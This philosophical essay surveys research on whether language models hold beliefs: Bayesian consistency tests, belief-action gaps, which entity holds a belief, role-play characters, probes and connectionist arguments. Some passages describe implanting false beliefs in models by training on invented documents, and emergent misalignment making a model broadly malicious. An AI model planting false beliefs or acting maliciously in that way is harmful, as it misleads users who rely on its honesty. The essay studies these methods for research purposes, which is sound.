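Several other studies suggest that language models are too inconsistent to have beliefs. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One experiment used Bayes' theorem, the rule for how far new evidence should change a probability. The researchers showed a model some of a patient's measurements, asked for the probability that the patient had diabetes, then revealed the other measurements and asked again. They also asked how likely the new measurements would be for someone with diabetes and for someone without it. Bayes' theorem gives the second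 probability that would be consistent with the model's other answers. The most consistent model missed it by about 24 percentage points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash by about 50. For every model except GPT-4o, the second probability was a worse guide to the real diagnosis than the first, even though the model had more information.

Pal and colleagues also asked models how likely various future events were and then had them bet at the odds on a forecasting site. A model that gives an event a 30% chance should bet on it if the market gives it 20%. No model chose the side its own estimate favoured more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time. Yet the models' bets followed a settled pattern, even though it didn't match their stated confidence. The models mostly bet on the same sides when the researchers changed what they should try to maximise.

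A third experiment gave a more favourable result. The more confident a model is in an answer, the more often it should defend it when a user says it is wrong. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means the model always becomes more likely to stand by its answer as its confidence rises, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. A small Llama model scored −0.89 on one set of questions by one measure of confidence, meaning it became more likely to abandon its answer as its confidence rose.

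Yamin and colleagues tested more recent models, including GPT-5, on four kinds of medical diagnosis. They asked for a probability in one conversation and, in another, a decision to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. Their main test checks whether a model's decisions draw on information that its stated probabilities leave out. Suppose a model gives two patients the same 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses only one of them. If the diagnosed patient in such pairs is usually the one who is ill, the decisions must be using additional information. All sixteen combinations of model and task showed some of this, though usually only a little for the stronger models. Using the decision along with the stated probability to predict the true diagnosis reduced the error by about 5% or 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, compared with 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Decisions also tended to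 move towards diagnosis as the stated probability rose, and only one combination clearly broke this pattern.

The same models did worse when tested on whether their probabilities were consistent with each other. Suppose a model estimates that half of a group of patients smoke, and that the chance of disease is 50% for smokers and 20% for non-smokers. Its estimate for a patient whose smoking status it isn't given should be 35%. The models often missed such averages by much more than a simple statistical method did, and those that acted most consistently on their stated probabilities weren't reliably closer.

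Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measured how far models depart from Bayes' theorem when they take in evidence in different ways. Some ways led to nearly perfect updates, while in others the models seemed to use a learned rule of thumb, which often gave better results on the task. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' assumptions about the world are inaccurate. Similarly, a doctor who greatly overestimates the accuracy of a blood test will be misled if she applies Bayes' theorem faithfully, and might do better with a rough habit of not changing her mind too much.

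### Whether the results conflict

Most of these findings are compatible with Smolin and Wilder's. Smolin and Wilder test whether one degree of belief explains a model's different answers about a case, while Chen and colleagues test whether the degree of belief changes correctly when evidence arrives. A model could do well on the first test and badly on the second, just as a person can act quite consistently on an opinion she has formed badly. People also break the rules of probability, as Smolin and Wilder point out, and we don't conclude that they have no beliefs.

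Pal and colleagues found that models' stated confidence was a poor guide to how they bet, but Smolin and Wilder found that it was a good one. Part of the reason must be that Smolin and Wilder's later study included much stronger models, since its weaker models did badly too. The tasks also differed. Smolin and Wilder stated the possible winnings and loss and told the models to reason before answering, whereas Pal and colleagues' models had to compare their own probability with a market's. In the diabetes experiment, Pal and colleagues allowed only a one-letter answer and took the confidence from the probabilities of the two letters. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that models that don't reason first are bad at updating on evidence.

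However, more capable models still show the gap between belief and action. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked twelve leading models to predict which way a market would move, which nobody could have known. As he added more professional-looking evidence, the rate at which they committed to a prediction rose from 6.5% to 54%, but the probabilities they stated hardly changed. A fabricated display had about the same effect as real market data. In Smolin and Wilder's formula, the display seems to have raised α without changing z. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) similarly found that models could often say how unsure they were but did not become more careful when mistakes carried severe penalties, as if τ had no effect on their decisions.

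Other studies have found a closer match between belief and action, or a less troubling gap. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), the models' stated beliefs agreed well with the options they chose. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examined 682 points where an agent's preferred action changed and found that the accuracy of its reports about its surroundings changed at only 14 of them. This need not be incoherent, since a chess player can see where every piece stands and still switch from a good move to a bad one.

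An interpretationist has to take Aggarwal's result more seriously, because an invented chart gives an agent no good reason to be bolder. The reasonable conclusion is that attributing beliefs to strong models predicts their behavior well in some kinds of situation and badly in others, as Chalmers allows for quasi-beliefs.

### Beliefs that change from one run to the next

A language model's tokens are chosen partly at random, so it can reason differently about the same case on different occasions. Smolin and Wilder studied this with a branching test on two models. For each of thirty cases in a domain, they had the model write five passages of reasoning, without asking it for a number. They then ran it five times from the end of each passage, asking for a probability each time. Answers that followed the same passage were more alike, and typically about half of the variation in the answers about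 a case depended on which passage they followed.

They then put all sixteen questions after each passage. Answers to some of the questions predicted the other answers after the same passage better than they predicted answers after a different passage about the same case, but they still predicted the latter fairly well. The degree of belief seems to come partly from the weights and the facts of the case, and partly from what the model happened to write.

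In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), the philosopher Bernard Williams suggests that a state which changes too often for internal reasons is less like a belief than a kind of "propositional mood". If someone is sure on Monday that his friend is loyal, doubts it on Tuesday and is sure again on Wednesday, without learning anything new about him, he doesn't really have an opinion about the friend's loyalty.

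Whether z is a mood in this sense depends on what is in the passages. In a game of Werewolf, one passage might mention that Jamie avoided accusing anyone, while another leaves it out. A jury that heard the same trial twice might differ in the same way, and we would say that it had formed a different opinion each time. Variation among answers that follow the same passage is more troubling, because there is less to explain it. We can't judge how serious this is from the figure of one half, which is only a share of the total variation. If a model's answers all lie between 0.58 and 0.62, the model has a steady opinion, whatever the variation depends on.

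There is also direct evidence that a model's probabilities can change without new information. A rational agent can't predict which way its own beliefs will move, because if it expects to be more confident tomorrow, it should be more confident now. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) tests for this by having a model answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers left in the context. The model learns nothing about the question from its own answers, yet the paper reports that the model's probabilities drifted in the early rounds, which is the sort of change Williams had in mind.

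Other instability may be a sign that a model doesn't know the answer. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) ran four models repeatedly on the same 200 questions and found that, on average, an agent took between 2.3 and 4.2 different courses of action in ten runs. Agents were right at least 82% of the time when they took only one or two courses of action, but between 41% and 65% of the time when they took four or more. A model could therefore have firm beliefs about some questions and only passing inclinations about others, as people often do.

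### Models, conversations and threads

If the degree of belief depends on the passage as well as the weights, it is unclear what has the belief. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, set out the main candidates: the model itself, meaning the design and the trained weights; the hardware that runs it; and what they call a virtual instance, the model as it runs in one conversation, whichever machines it runs on.

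The hardware is the least promising candidate for what would hold a chatbot's beliefs. A company may process one message of a conversation in New York, the next in Texas and the third in California, and a single chip may handle many unrelated conversations at the same time. If beliefs belonged to the chips, a user who corrected a chatbot might be talking to a different believer by the next message.

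Chalmers also rejects the model as the holder of quasi-beliefs, because it is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently in different contexts. He instead locates quasi-beliefs in a thread, a series of virtual instances that each take over the conversation from the last. He compares this with the characters in the television series *Severance*, who have separate memories at work and at home. Unlike a virtual instance, a thread can continue even if the company switches to another model halfway through.

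Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman take an interpretationist view in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). They say we should look for whatever we can predict best by attributing to it a fairly simple and coherent set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system more finely than we need to. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Goldstein and Lederman agree with Chalmers that the model as a whole is too varied to qualify.

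The experiments support this only in part. In Smolin and Wilder's main test, one number predicted most of the sixteen answers about a patient, even though the answers came from separate prompts. That number must therefore describe something the runs share, namely how the model responds to that patient. But *From Prompts to Posteriors* found that probabilities from different conversations often broke basic rules, such as the requirement that the probabilities of all the alternatives add up to 1, while stronger models mostly followed the rules within one conversation. Under Goldstein and Lederman's criterion, some beliefs may therefore belong to the model and others to a single conversation. For example, if nearly every run of a model says that Paris is the capital of France, crediting each conversation with its own belief adds nothing, but if a model has just worked out from a transcript that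 Jamie is a werewolf, the belief belongs to that conversation.

Jonathan Birch doubts that even a single conversation contains anything lasting enough to have a mind. He argues that only the transcript and the unchanged weights connect one step with the next, and he calls the appearance of a lasting conversation partner the "persisting interlocutor illusion". Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also draws on what it computed earlier. When Llama 3 70B predicts a token after reading a hundred others, it can retrieve information through 64,000 channels, each carrying 128 numbers. Beckmann and Butlin think these connections are rich enough to hold a virtual instance together, and that this is a reason to favour the virtual instance over Chalmers's thread.

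Birch could answer that the transcript and the weights determine those numbers, so the company could delete and recalculate them. But having a belief requires less continuity than remaining the same person or conscious subject. If a user mentions an allergy and the model later leaves nuts out of a recipe, something in the conversation has taken in information and used it. For an interpretationist, that is enough for belief, even if Birch is right that nobody persists from one message to the next.

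The believer is easier to identify when a system has its own memory. *AI Wellbeing* describes a simulated town where each inhabitant is a language agent with a file of observations, goals and plans in ordinary English. A program selects the relevant entries and gives them to a language model, which plans the agent's day. One agent had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents and asked what they would like to do. The same model served every agent, so swapping two agents' files would have given each the other's opinions about the neighbours. Such beliefs belong to the whole agent, including its file, rather than to the model or any one run of it.

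### The character a model plays

A chatbot playing Charles Darwin may insist that light travels through a substance called the ether, though it will say otherwise when it answers as itself. An interpretationist who looked only at the role-play might attribute the belief to the model. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) investigated whether role-play changes only what models say or also what they believe.

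The researchers used ten historical figures and five typical characters from past periods. For each, they collected false statements that the person would have accepted. They produced the characters in a language model by several methods, from a simple instruction to further training, then ran two kinds of check. One used a probe, a small classifier trained here to separate true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. The other presented a false statement as something the model had said, then challenged the model with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree."

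After training on 300 answers in character, a model gave the character's identity almost every time. But the probe's reading for the character's false beliefs rose by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is its average for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones. When challenged, the model defended those beliefs just 14% of the time.

Deeper training had more effect. One method gave the model a written account of the character's outlook and then trained it on the character's reflections about itself. The probe reading rose by 0.12 on the larger of two models, which defended the false statements 62% of the time. The biggest internal change came from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model broadly malicious. The probe reading for false claims about historical evils rose by 0.28, and the model defended false statements 56% of the time and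 reasoned from them 82% of the time when answering further questions.

These are differences of degree, and Sturgeon and colleagues warn that the probe might be detecting something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in a text. The behaviour is still informative without the probe. Attributing a belief to a model is much less useful for predicting what it does if the model abandons the claim when challenged and seldom reasons from it. Interpretationists therefore don't have to attribute to a model whatever its characters say, as long as they consider more than the words spoken in character.

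In some cases, further investigation may not settle whether a model believes what it says. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that it can be unclear whether a prompt has made a model lie, play a part or change its belief. If the prompt contains a false news report and the model repeats it, the model might be going along with a story or might have accepted the report as evidence.

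Beckmann and Butlin take seriously the possibility that the characters a language model produces have beliefs. Researchers have found directions in a model's internal activity, called persona vectors, that correspond to character traits and help determine how the model behaves. A lasting character could therefore have a basis in the model that a brief performance lacks. Beckmann and Butlin consider two views of the mind promising. On one, the mind is the character as it appears in a single conversation, and on the other, it is the character as the model produces it across conversations.

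The second view fits Smolin and Wilder's main result well. Their prompts did not ask for a particular character, so the models presumably answered throughout as the helpful assistant that developers train them to be. This may be part of the reason one number predicted answers from separate conversations. Repeating the sixteen questions with a different character for each would show how much of the belief belongs to the model and how much to the assistant.

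## Whether anything inside the network is the belief

Smolin and Wilder could predict most of a model's answers about a patient from a single number, without looking inside the model for anything that matched that number. An interpretationist doesn't need to look, because she thinks predictive success is enough for belief. A representational realist thinks that having a belief means having an inner state with the belief's content and causal role.

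Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe a belief as an internal state that carries information, can have effects, has content that can be true or false, and plays a certain role in the system. If a woman picks up an umbrella because she believes it is raining, then something in her represents the rain and helped cause her to pick it up. Anyone who knew of her belief could have predicted that she would take the umbrella. But if she takes it every day out of habit, that prediction would still come true even though her belief played no part in her taking it.

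We could expose the habit by waiting for a dry day, but testing more predictions doesn't always help. Block's machine, which stores a reply to every possible remark, would pass any test we could give it in an hour's conversation. But no part of it is the belief that the restaurant is open, because each stored conversation has its own copy of the words, and changing one copy would leave the others unchanged.

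### What we assume about beliefs

Networks don't store whole conversations, but they might still lack the states a realist is looking for. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that one kind of network lacks them. They began with an assumption they find in everyday talk about the mind, which they call propositional modularity. On this assumption, beliefs are functionally discrete states that have a meaning and help to cause other beliefs and, in the end, behaviour.

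"Functionally discrete" means that a person can gain or lose a belief on its own, and that the belief can have effects on its own. Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. He needed to know something about cars and refrigerators to have that belief, but he can lose the belief and keep that knowledge.

We also assume that one belief can lead someone to a conclusion while another belief that supports the same conclusion plays no part. Inspector Clouseau hears a butler claim that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. He could infer from either belief that the butler is lying. If he does conclude this, we assume there is a fact about whether he reasoned from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train,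 or both.

Older computer models of memory fitted this picture well. In a semantic network, each proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A programmer can check whether a particular search activated the node for "cats have paws", and can delete that node without changing anything else.

### Networks A and B

Ramsey and colleagues then built a network that worked differently. Network A had 16 input units, one output unit and four hidden units between them. They trained it to tell ten true sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", from six false ones, such as "Fish have fleas". Each sentence was encoded as 16 ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the trait attributed to it, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. They trained the network until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. It also judged two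 new sentences correctly, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales".

The information that dogs have fur is hard to locate in Network A. A network of this shape has 64 weights on the connections into its four hidden units and four more on the connections from those units to the output unit. Each hidden and output unit also has a bias, a fixed number added to its sum, which brings the total to 73 numbers. An input of zero contributes nothing, so only 41 of the 73 affect the answer to "Dogs have fur". But 33 of those 41 also affect the answer to "Cats have fur", and no group of weights affects only the answer about dogs' fur.

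Network B had the same training as Network A, plus one more sentence, "Fish have eggs". Adding that sentence to a semantic network would add one node. But Network B differed from Network A in many weights and biases, and each of these also helped determine the answers to other sentences. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that no part of Network B is the belief that fish have eggs, and that it makes no sense to ask whether that belief played a role in a particular answer.

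Comparing A and B shows less than it seems to, because two networks trained on the same sentences from different random starting weights would usually differ throughout as well. The overlap within each network matters more. But the variety of possible networks supports another argument. We expect people who believe that dogs have fur to have something psychological in common. Countless networks could store that information, and Ramsey and colleagues saw nothing those networks share that we could describe in terms of units and weights.

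Ramsey and colleagues concluded that if the best account of human belief and memory turns out to be a certain kind of network, then there are no beliefs, just as there is no phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Such networks must spread their information widely, have hidden units that don't individually stand for anything, and be meant as an account of thinking itself, not of the machinery beneath it. Ramsey and colleagues did not argue that human memory is like this. They pointed out that someone who is certain that people have beliefs can use the same argument to conclude that it isn't.

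The argument is more direct for artificial networks because it doesn't need to assume that people's minds work like Network A. If belief requires propositional modularity, and Ramsey and colleagues are right about how Network A stores its information, then Network A has no beliefs.

### Clark's and Egan's replies

Some critics proposed that the belief is the pattern of activity in the hidden units. When Network A is given "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and another sentence produces another pattern. Ramsey and colleagues answered that beliefs last longer than these patterns. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but a network like A keeps a pattern only until it receives the next sentence. The network's disposition to produce the pattern does last, but Ramsey and colleagues saw no way to separate that disposition from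 the network's dispositions to respond to other sentences.

Andy Clark thought that we could say which belief caused an action without finding a separate state for it. His test, as Stich describes it in *Do True Believers Exist?*, is to ask whether the person would still have acted without the belief. If I see a car crash and dial 999, my belief that there was a crash passes, because I wouldn't have called without it, but my belief that cats have fur fails. Stich objects that the test gives the wrong result when a second belief could have led to the same conclusion. Suppose Clouseau reached his conclusion from a belief about the train. Without that belief, he might have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test would then wrongly rule out the belief about the train as a cause.

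Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, found a gap earlier in the argument. Ramsey and colleagues inferred that a network's representation of a proposition can't be a cause because no separate part of the network represents that proposition. This follows only if a cause has to be a separate part, and they gave no reason to think it does. Egan compares a belief to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. Geneticists treat the gene as a distinct thing with a distinct effect. The chemical structure that makes it up may have no distinct role in biochemical theory, but nobody concludes from this that the gene doesn't cause the disease. She also cites a simple network, built by Forster and Saidel, in which one representation can be added or deleted even though it is spread over the network.

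Egan is right about the gap. A radio aerial shows how something can be spread out and still be separable. The current in it is the sum of the signals from every station in range, and no part of the wire carries only one station's signal. Yet a tuner can pick out a single station, and a filter can remove it and leave the others. But Egan's reply shows only that a spread-out belief is possible. To show that a network has one, somebody has to find a method that picks out a single belief in the network, as a tuner picks out a station.

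In 1990, Ramsey and colleagues conceded that the discovery of a hidden system of discrete encoding would seriously undermine their argument, but thought it was up to their critics to show that one was likely. Since then, researchers have developed ways to search a network's activity for particular pieces of information and to change what they find. The networks have changed too, and a language model can now draw on what it computed earlier in a conversation, so it isn't limited to one fleeting pattern of activity.

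### Finding a direction for truth

The usual tool for the search is a probe. Suppose the layer we are studying had only two units. We give the model four statements whose truth we know. The true ones produce the activations (2, 3) and (4, 3), and the false ones (0, 1) and (2, 1). The averages are (3, 3) for the true statements and (1, 1) for the false ones, and the difference between them, (2, 2), is our candidate for a direction of truth. To see how far a statement lies along it, we multiply each of its activations by 2 and add the results. The four statements score 10, 14, 2 and 6, so a cut-off of 8 separates the true from the false. A new statement with activations of (3, 2) would score 10, and the probe would classify it as true. Real layers have thousands of units, and researchers often use more elaborate methods to find the direction, but the idea is the same.

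Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, discuss a model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. By applying probes to the model's activations, researchers could tell whether each of the 64 squares held a black piece, a white piece or nothing, with an error rate of 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have inner representations of the world, but they don't think such representations are enough for belief.

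A probe can find information in a network's activations even if the network doesn't use it. To find out whether the model uses a direction, researchers change the activations along that direction and let the model continue. In the example with two units, we could take the true statement at (2, 3) and subtract (2, 2), which gives (0, 1), the same activations as one of the false statements. If the model's answer then changes from true to false, the direction affected the answer. Chalmers reports that when the Othello model's activations for a black disc on a square were changed to those for a white one, the model made moves that suited a white disc.

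Such interventions could also answer Stich's objection to Clark. Suppose a model stores both of Clouseau's facts and has just concluded that the butler is lying. An experimenter could remove the train information while keeping the activity that carries the hotel information exactly as it was in the original run, so that the hotel information can't compensate for the loss. If the conclusion disappears, the model was relying on the train information. This gives a clear meaning to the question that Ramsey and colleagues thought senseless, provided the experimenter can find the two pieces of information separately.

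### Four standards for a belief-like state

A direction that separates true statements from false ones may not represent truth. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards for belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree, and Herrmann and Levinstein think that the better a state meets the standards, the more useful it is to treat that state as a belief.

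To meet the accuracy standard, the state must be right about most things the model should know. Herrmann and Levinstein restrict this to settled questions, since we can't grade a probe's answers about free will or Keynesian economics. They considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, because a model trained on falsehoods might reasonably believe them. They chose truth because it is easier to check and because true beliefs would help explain why models perform so well.

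Coherence means that the state fits together logically. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning shouldn't change the result. An early probe met the first standard but not this one. Azaria and Mitchell had trained it on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", and it was right more than 80% of the time on a set of common facts. But the statements contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after they gave the probe some training on other negated sentences, which shows that it hadn't found truth.

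Coherence isn't enough either. Suppose a probe has found a direction for what people commonly say. It would look like a truth probe on a list of settled facts, since nearly everyone says that Paris is the capital of France. It would also handle negation, because few people say that Paris isn't. Herrmann and Levinstein make the same point about a direction for what most Westerners believe. We could test the probe on popular errors, such as the claim that we use only a tenth of our brains, but a high score might mean that the model shares the error.

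The standard of use, which requires that a state affect the model's output in the way a belief should, can help here. A model might draw on the claim about our brains when it writes small talk for a character or when it answers a neurologist's questions about a brain injury, but only the neurologist needs the claim to be true. If changing the direction alters the small talk but not the medical answers, the direction represents common opinion. If the medical answers change too, it is a better candidate for belief. Herrmann and Levinstein warn that such tests are difficult because we seldom know what a model is trying to do. True beliefs would be as useful to a liar as to an honest adviser, but the two would say very different things.

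Uniformity requires that the same method of reading the state work for different subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein cite discouraging evidence from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction separating true from false could differ even between plain and negated statements about cities. To a realist, uniformity seems the least important of the four standards, since we would still say that a person had beliefs about both geography and arithmetic if her brain stored them in different ways. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model that tracks truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense. Their reason for the standard is largely practical, since we can't learn anything new from a method that works only where we already know the answers.

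### Putting a false belief into a model

Truth, common opinion and the training text usually agree, so it is hard to tell what a probe has found. One way around this is to give a model a false belief. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false claims in the language model Llama 3.3 70B, normally one at a time. Some claims concerned events after the model's training data ended, and others were plausible but false reports of earlier events. Others were technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The rest contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

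They compared three methods. The first was to put a persuasive description in the prompt, chosen as the best of twenty. The second was to make small, targeted changes to the weights. The third was to train the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, written as if the claim were true and mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

To test how far a belief had spread, Slocum and colleagues set tasks that depended on it without mentioning it. If a model believes that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, the belief should affect how it writes software for an oven, describes safety rules for a commercial bakery or estimates what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. They then challenged the belief by telling the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, asking it to find the mistakes in a passage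 that assumed the claim, and having another model argue against it for four turns.

Prompting and training on invented documents both affected how models did the indirect tasks, while targeted editing did badly almost everywhere. Under pressure, the prompted models often gave up the claim, while the models trained on documents mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. Slocum and colleagues also trained another model, Qwen3-32B, on documents for six of the claims and had it reason at greater length before answering. The longer reasoning made almost no difference. Training on documents worked least well for claims that contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to accept the false law of gravity would use it to solve physics problems, but correctly identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

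An ordinary truth probe, trained on unrelated general knowledge, tended to classify the implanted claims as true and the real facts as false, except for the most absurd claims, in both the prompted models and those trained on documents. This makes it harder to settle questions of belief with a probe, because the prompted models were the ones that backed down when challenged. Perhaps they believed the claim briefly and then changed their minds. Or the probe may have detected what was assumed in the conversation, which a person can also keep track of without believing it. Friedman and Duede argue that methods of examining a model's internals are too fragile to settle whether models have beliefs, and results like this support them, at least where the probe is the only evidence.

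Slocum and colleagues ran a stricter test of whether any direction separates the implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. They put 20 false and 20 true claims into a smaller model, added 20 subjects they had left alone, and trained probes on 59 of the 60 before testing them on the last. The probes caught most of the falsehoods, but they missed every implanted falsehood about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The model seems to have stored at least these falsehoods in much the same way as facts. We can't conclude that it disbelieved the ones the probes caught, because the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have been detecting a trace of that.

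### A belief that the training never stated

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a less direct experiment, which drew on the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory that a few core beliefs about oneself, such as being incapable or unlovable, shape how a person reacts, what they notice and how they explain events. The researchers trained ten models, from 1.7 to 70 billion weights, on about 340 short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. The reactions in each set all came from one of six core beliefs, three negative and three positive, but hardly any contained a word that named the belief.

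The test consisted of 96 situations, each with six possible replies, one for each belief. The researchers took a model's choice to be the reply it gave the highest probability, after adjusting for length. They concentrated on five kinds of question that the training had not covered, such as how to cope with a setback or why something happened. Before training, the models chose the reply for a given belief 16.7% of the time on average, or one in six. Afterwards, they chose the reply for the trained belief between 31% and 41% of the time. Training on neutral reactions to the same events didn't produce this increase.

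The belief also affected tasks unrelated to the questionnaire. Wu and colleagues gave models factual questions with "I don't know" as an option. On questions that both versions could answer correctly without that option, the models trained to be "incapable" chose "I don't know" about three to six times as often as those trained to be "capable". We could easily explain the same behavior in a person as self-doubt.

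The most interesting results for a realist come from experiments on the models' activations and weights. The researchers found a direction for each belief, using only the kind of question covered in training, and added it to the activations of a model without that training. In many of the settings they tried, the model's answers to other kinds of question moved towards that belief, and the largest shifts were 30% to 60% of those produced by training. They also removed the component specific to one belief from the trained weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, this lowered the belief's share of choices among the three beliefs of its type (positive or negative) from 51.1% to 44.8%, while removing a different belief's component left it at 49.9%. This is a modest version of the separability that Ramsey and colleagues thought networks like theirs could not have.

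It is less clear that they removed a belief. A belief about one's competence should matter more at work than when a friend forgets to phone, but the trained beliefs showed up no more strongly in the situations they were relevant to. When the researchers subtracted each model's general preference for a reply after a neutral opening, the shift in Llama-3.1-8B fell to 6.1 points and no longer favoured the trained belief in particular. Much of the effect on the questionnaire may therefore be a tendency to produce certain kinds of sentence in any situation. The extra "I don't know" answers are harder to explain this way, though a habit of giving up might account for them. Wu and colleagues use "belief" only for a pattern of responses that behaves as the theory says a belief does.

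### Information that is cut off from inference

Even a state that carries information and affects behaviour may not be a belief. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978), Stich gave the example of the grammatical rules that linguists think we store. Suppose a speaker's brain stores a rule she has never heard of, and she reads that if this is a rule of her language, then Noam Chomsky is badly wrong about grammar. If she believed the rule, she would conclude that Chomsky is wrong. The stored rule doesn't lead her to that conclusion, though her brain uses it whenever she speaks. Stich called states like this subdoxastic, meaning below the level of belief. We normally have no conscious access to them, and they are cut off from most of the inferences that involve beliefs.

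It is unclear how to apply the test of conscious access to a network, but we can apply the test of inference, and Network A does badly on it. The information that dogs have fur can lead the network to output "true" for that sentence and can help it classify similar sentences, but the network can't combine it with the information that Rex is a dog to infer that Rex has fur. This is a reason to deny that Network A has beliefs, regardless of how it stores its information. A version with a separate unit for every sentence would satisfy more of propositional modularity, but it would still have no beliefs, because it couldn't use its information to make inferences.

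A language model can use a piece of information in some inferences but not in others that seem just as easy. Chalmers describes an experiment in which researchers found the layer that mattered most when a model completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and altered it so that the model produced "Rome" instead. The altered model also recommended flying to Rome to see the tower, which suggests a real change of belief. But when given the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not name the Eiffel Tower.

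The false claim about cakes did much better on Stich's test and plausibly counts as a belief, because it affected the model's software, safety advice and budgets. The false law of gravity falls in between, because the model relied on it in one task and rejected it in another. There is some evidence that such effects weaken gradually. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training models on liberal or conservative conversations had less effect on questions further in meaning from the training, but still affected their results on a test of gender bias.

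*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, which repeats some earlier work on implanted beliefs, suggests that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies more than crisp beliefs. That description fits the gravity case well. It fits the cake case less well, because there one change to what the model took to be true explains a wide range of behaviour. People also fail to connect things they believe, so a few missing inferences shouldn't rule out beliefs in a model. But if a piece of information affects only one or two narrow tasks, calling it a belief would suggest abilities the model doesn't have.

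### A log of a network's thoughts

Chalmers proposes a research programme, propositional interpretability, that would go well beyond testing one belief at a time. The aim is to explain a system's behaviour by finding its attitudes to propositions, including what it takes to be true, how confident it is and what its goals are. Ideally, this would produce a "thought log". For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement, with a credence of 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move. The system's current judgements would be in its activations and its standing beliefs in its weights.

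Chalmers thinks a system could have attitudes such as belief without being built around them, so he doesn't require a separate part for each one. He also allows for a broader class of attitudes that don't require a mind and that even a thermostat might have. Researchers can therefore study these attitudes without settling whether networks really believe anything, just as his term "quasi-belief" lets them describe behaviour without settling that question.

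Present methods are far from producing a thought log. Most probes need separate training for each proposition and can't find one that nobody thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders, networks that re-describe a model's activations using a few active units out of a very large number, are more open-ended. One for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million units, with only about a hundred active at a time, and one unit responded mainly to the Golden Gate Bridge. But these units mostly stand for concepts rather than whole propositions. If the units for "kill" and "humans" are both active, we still don't know whether the model is representing the instruction to kill humans or the instruction not to.

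Tsvetkov, in *Can We Interpret Artificial Neural Networks As Having Beliefs and Desires?*, doubts that the evidence shows that networks represent propositions at all. A network might hold enough information to settle whether a proposition is true without representing the proposition itself. The Othello model, for example, might represent the square e4 and the colour black separately, and the probe, rather than the model, might combine them into the claim that e4 is black.

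This is a good objection to relying on probes alone. It is less convincing about the Othello model as a whole, because the legal moves depend on which squares are black, and an unpaired list of squares and colours wouldn't determine them. The model must connect the two somehow, although it might do so only while choosing a move. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues that looked for this kind of connection directly. They trained one probe to find names in a model's activations, another to find countries, and a third to find which name the model had tied to which country. Together, the probes could recover, for example, the proposition that Greg lives in Italy.

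Tsvetkov also worries that the approach could produce so many propositional interpretations of a network that they would explain little. Chalmers recognises a version of this problem. If a system believes that it is raining, it arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, that it is raining or Greg lives in Italy, and so on without end. He suggests logging only the attitudes that are active or important, which seems reasonable, since nobody could list all of a person's beliefs either.

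Her remaining doubt, which is harder to answer, is whether we can reliably tell which attitude a state of the network amounts to. Suppose a model has read that Greg lives in Italy, and the probes recover the proposition. The model might have accepted it as a fact about Greg, tracked it as part of a story, or supposed it for the sake of argument. The probes could give the same reading in all three cases. To tell them apart, we would have to see what the model does with the information, for example whether it puts an Italian address on Greg's parcel after the story ends.

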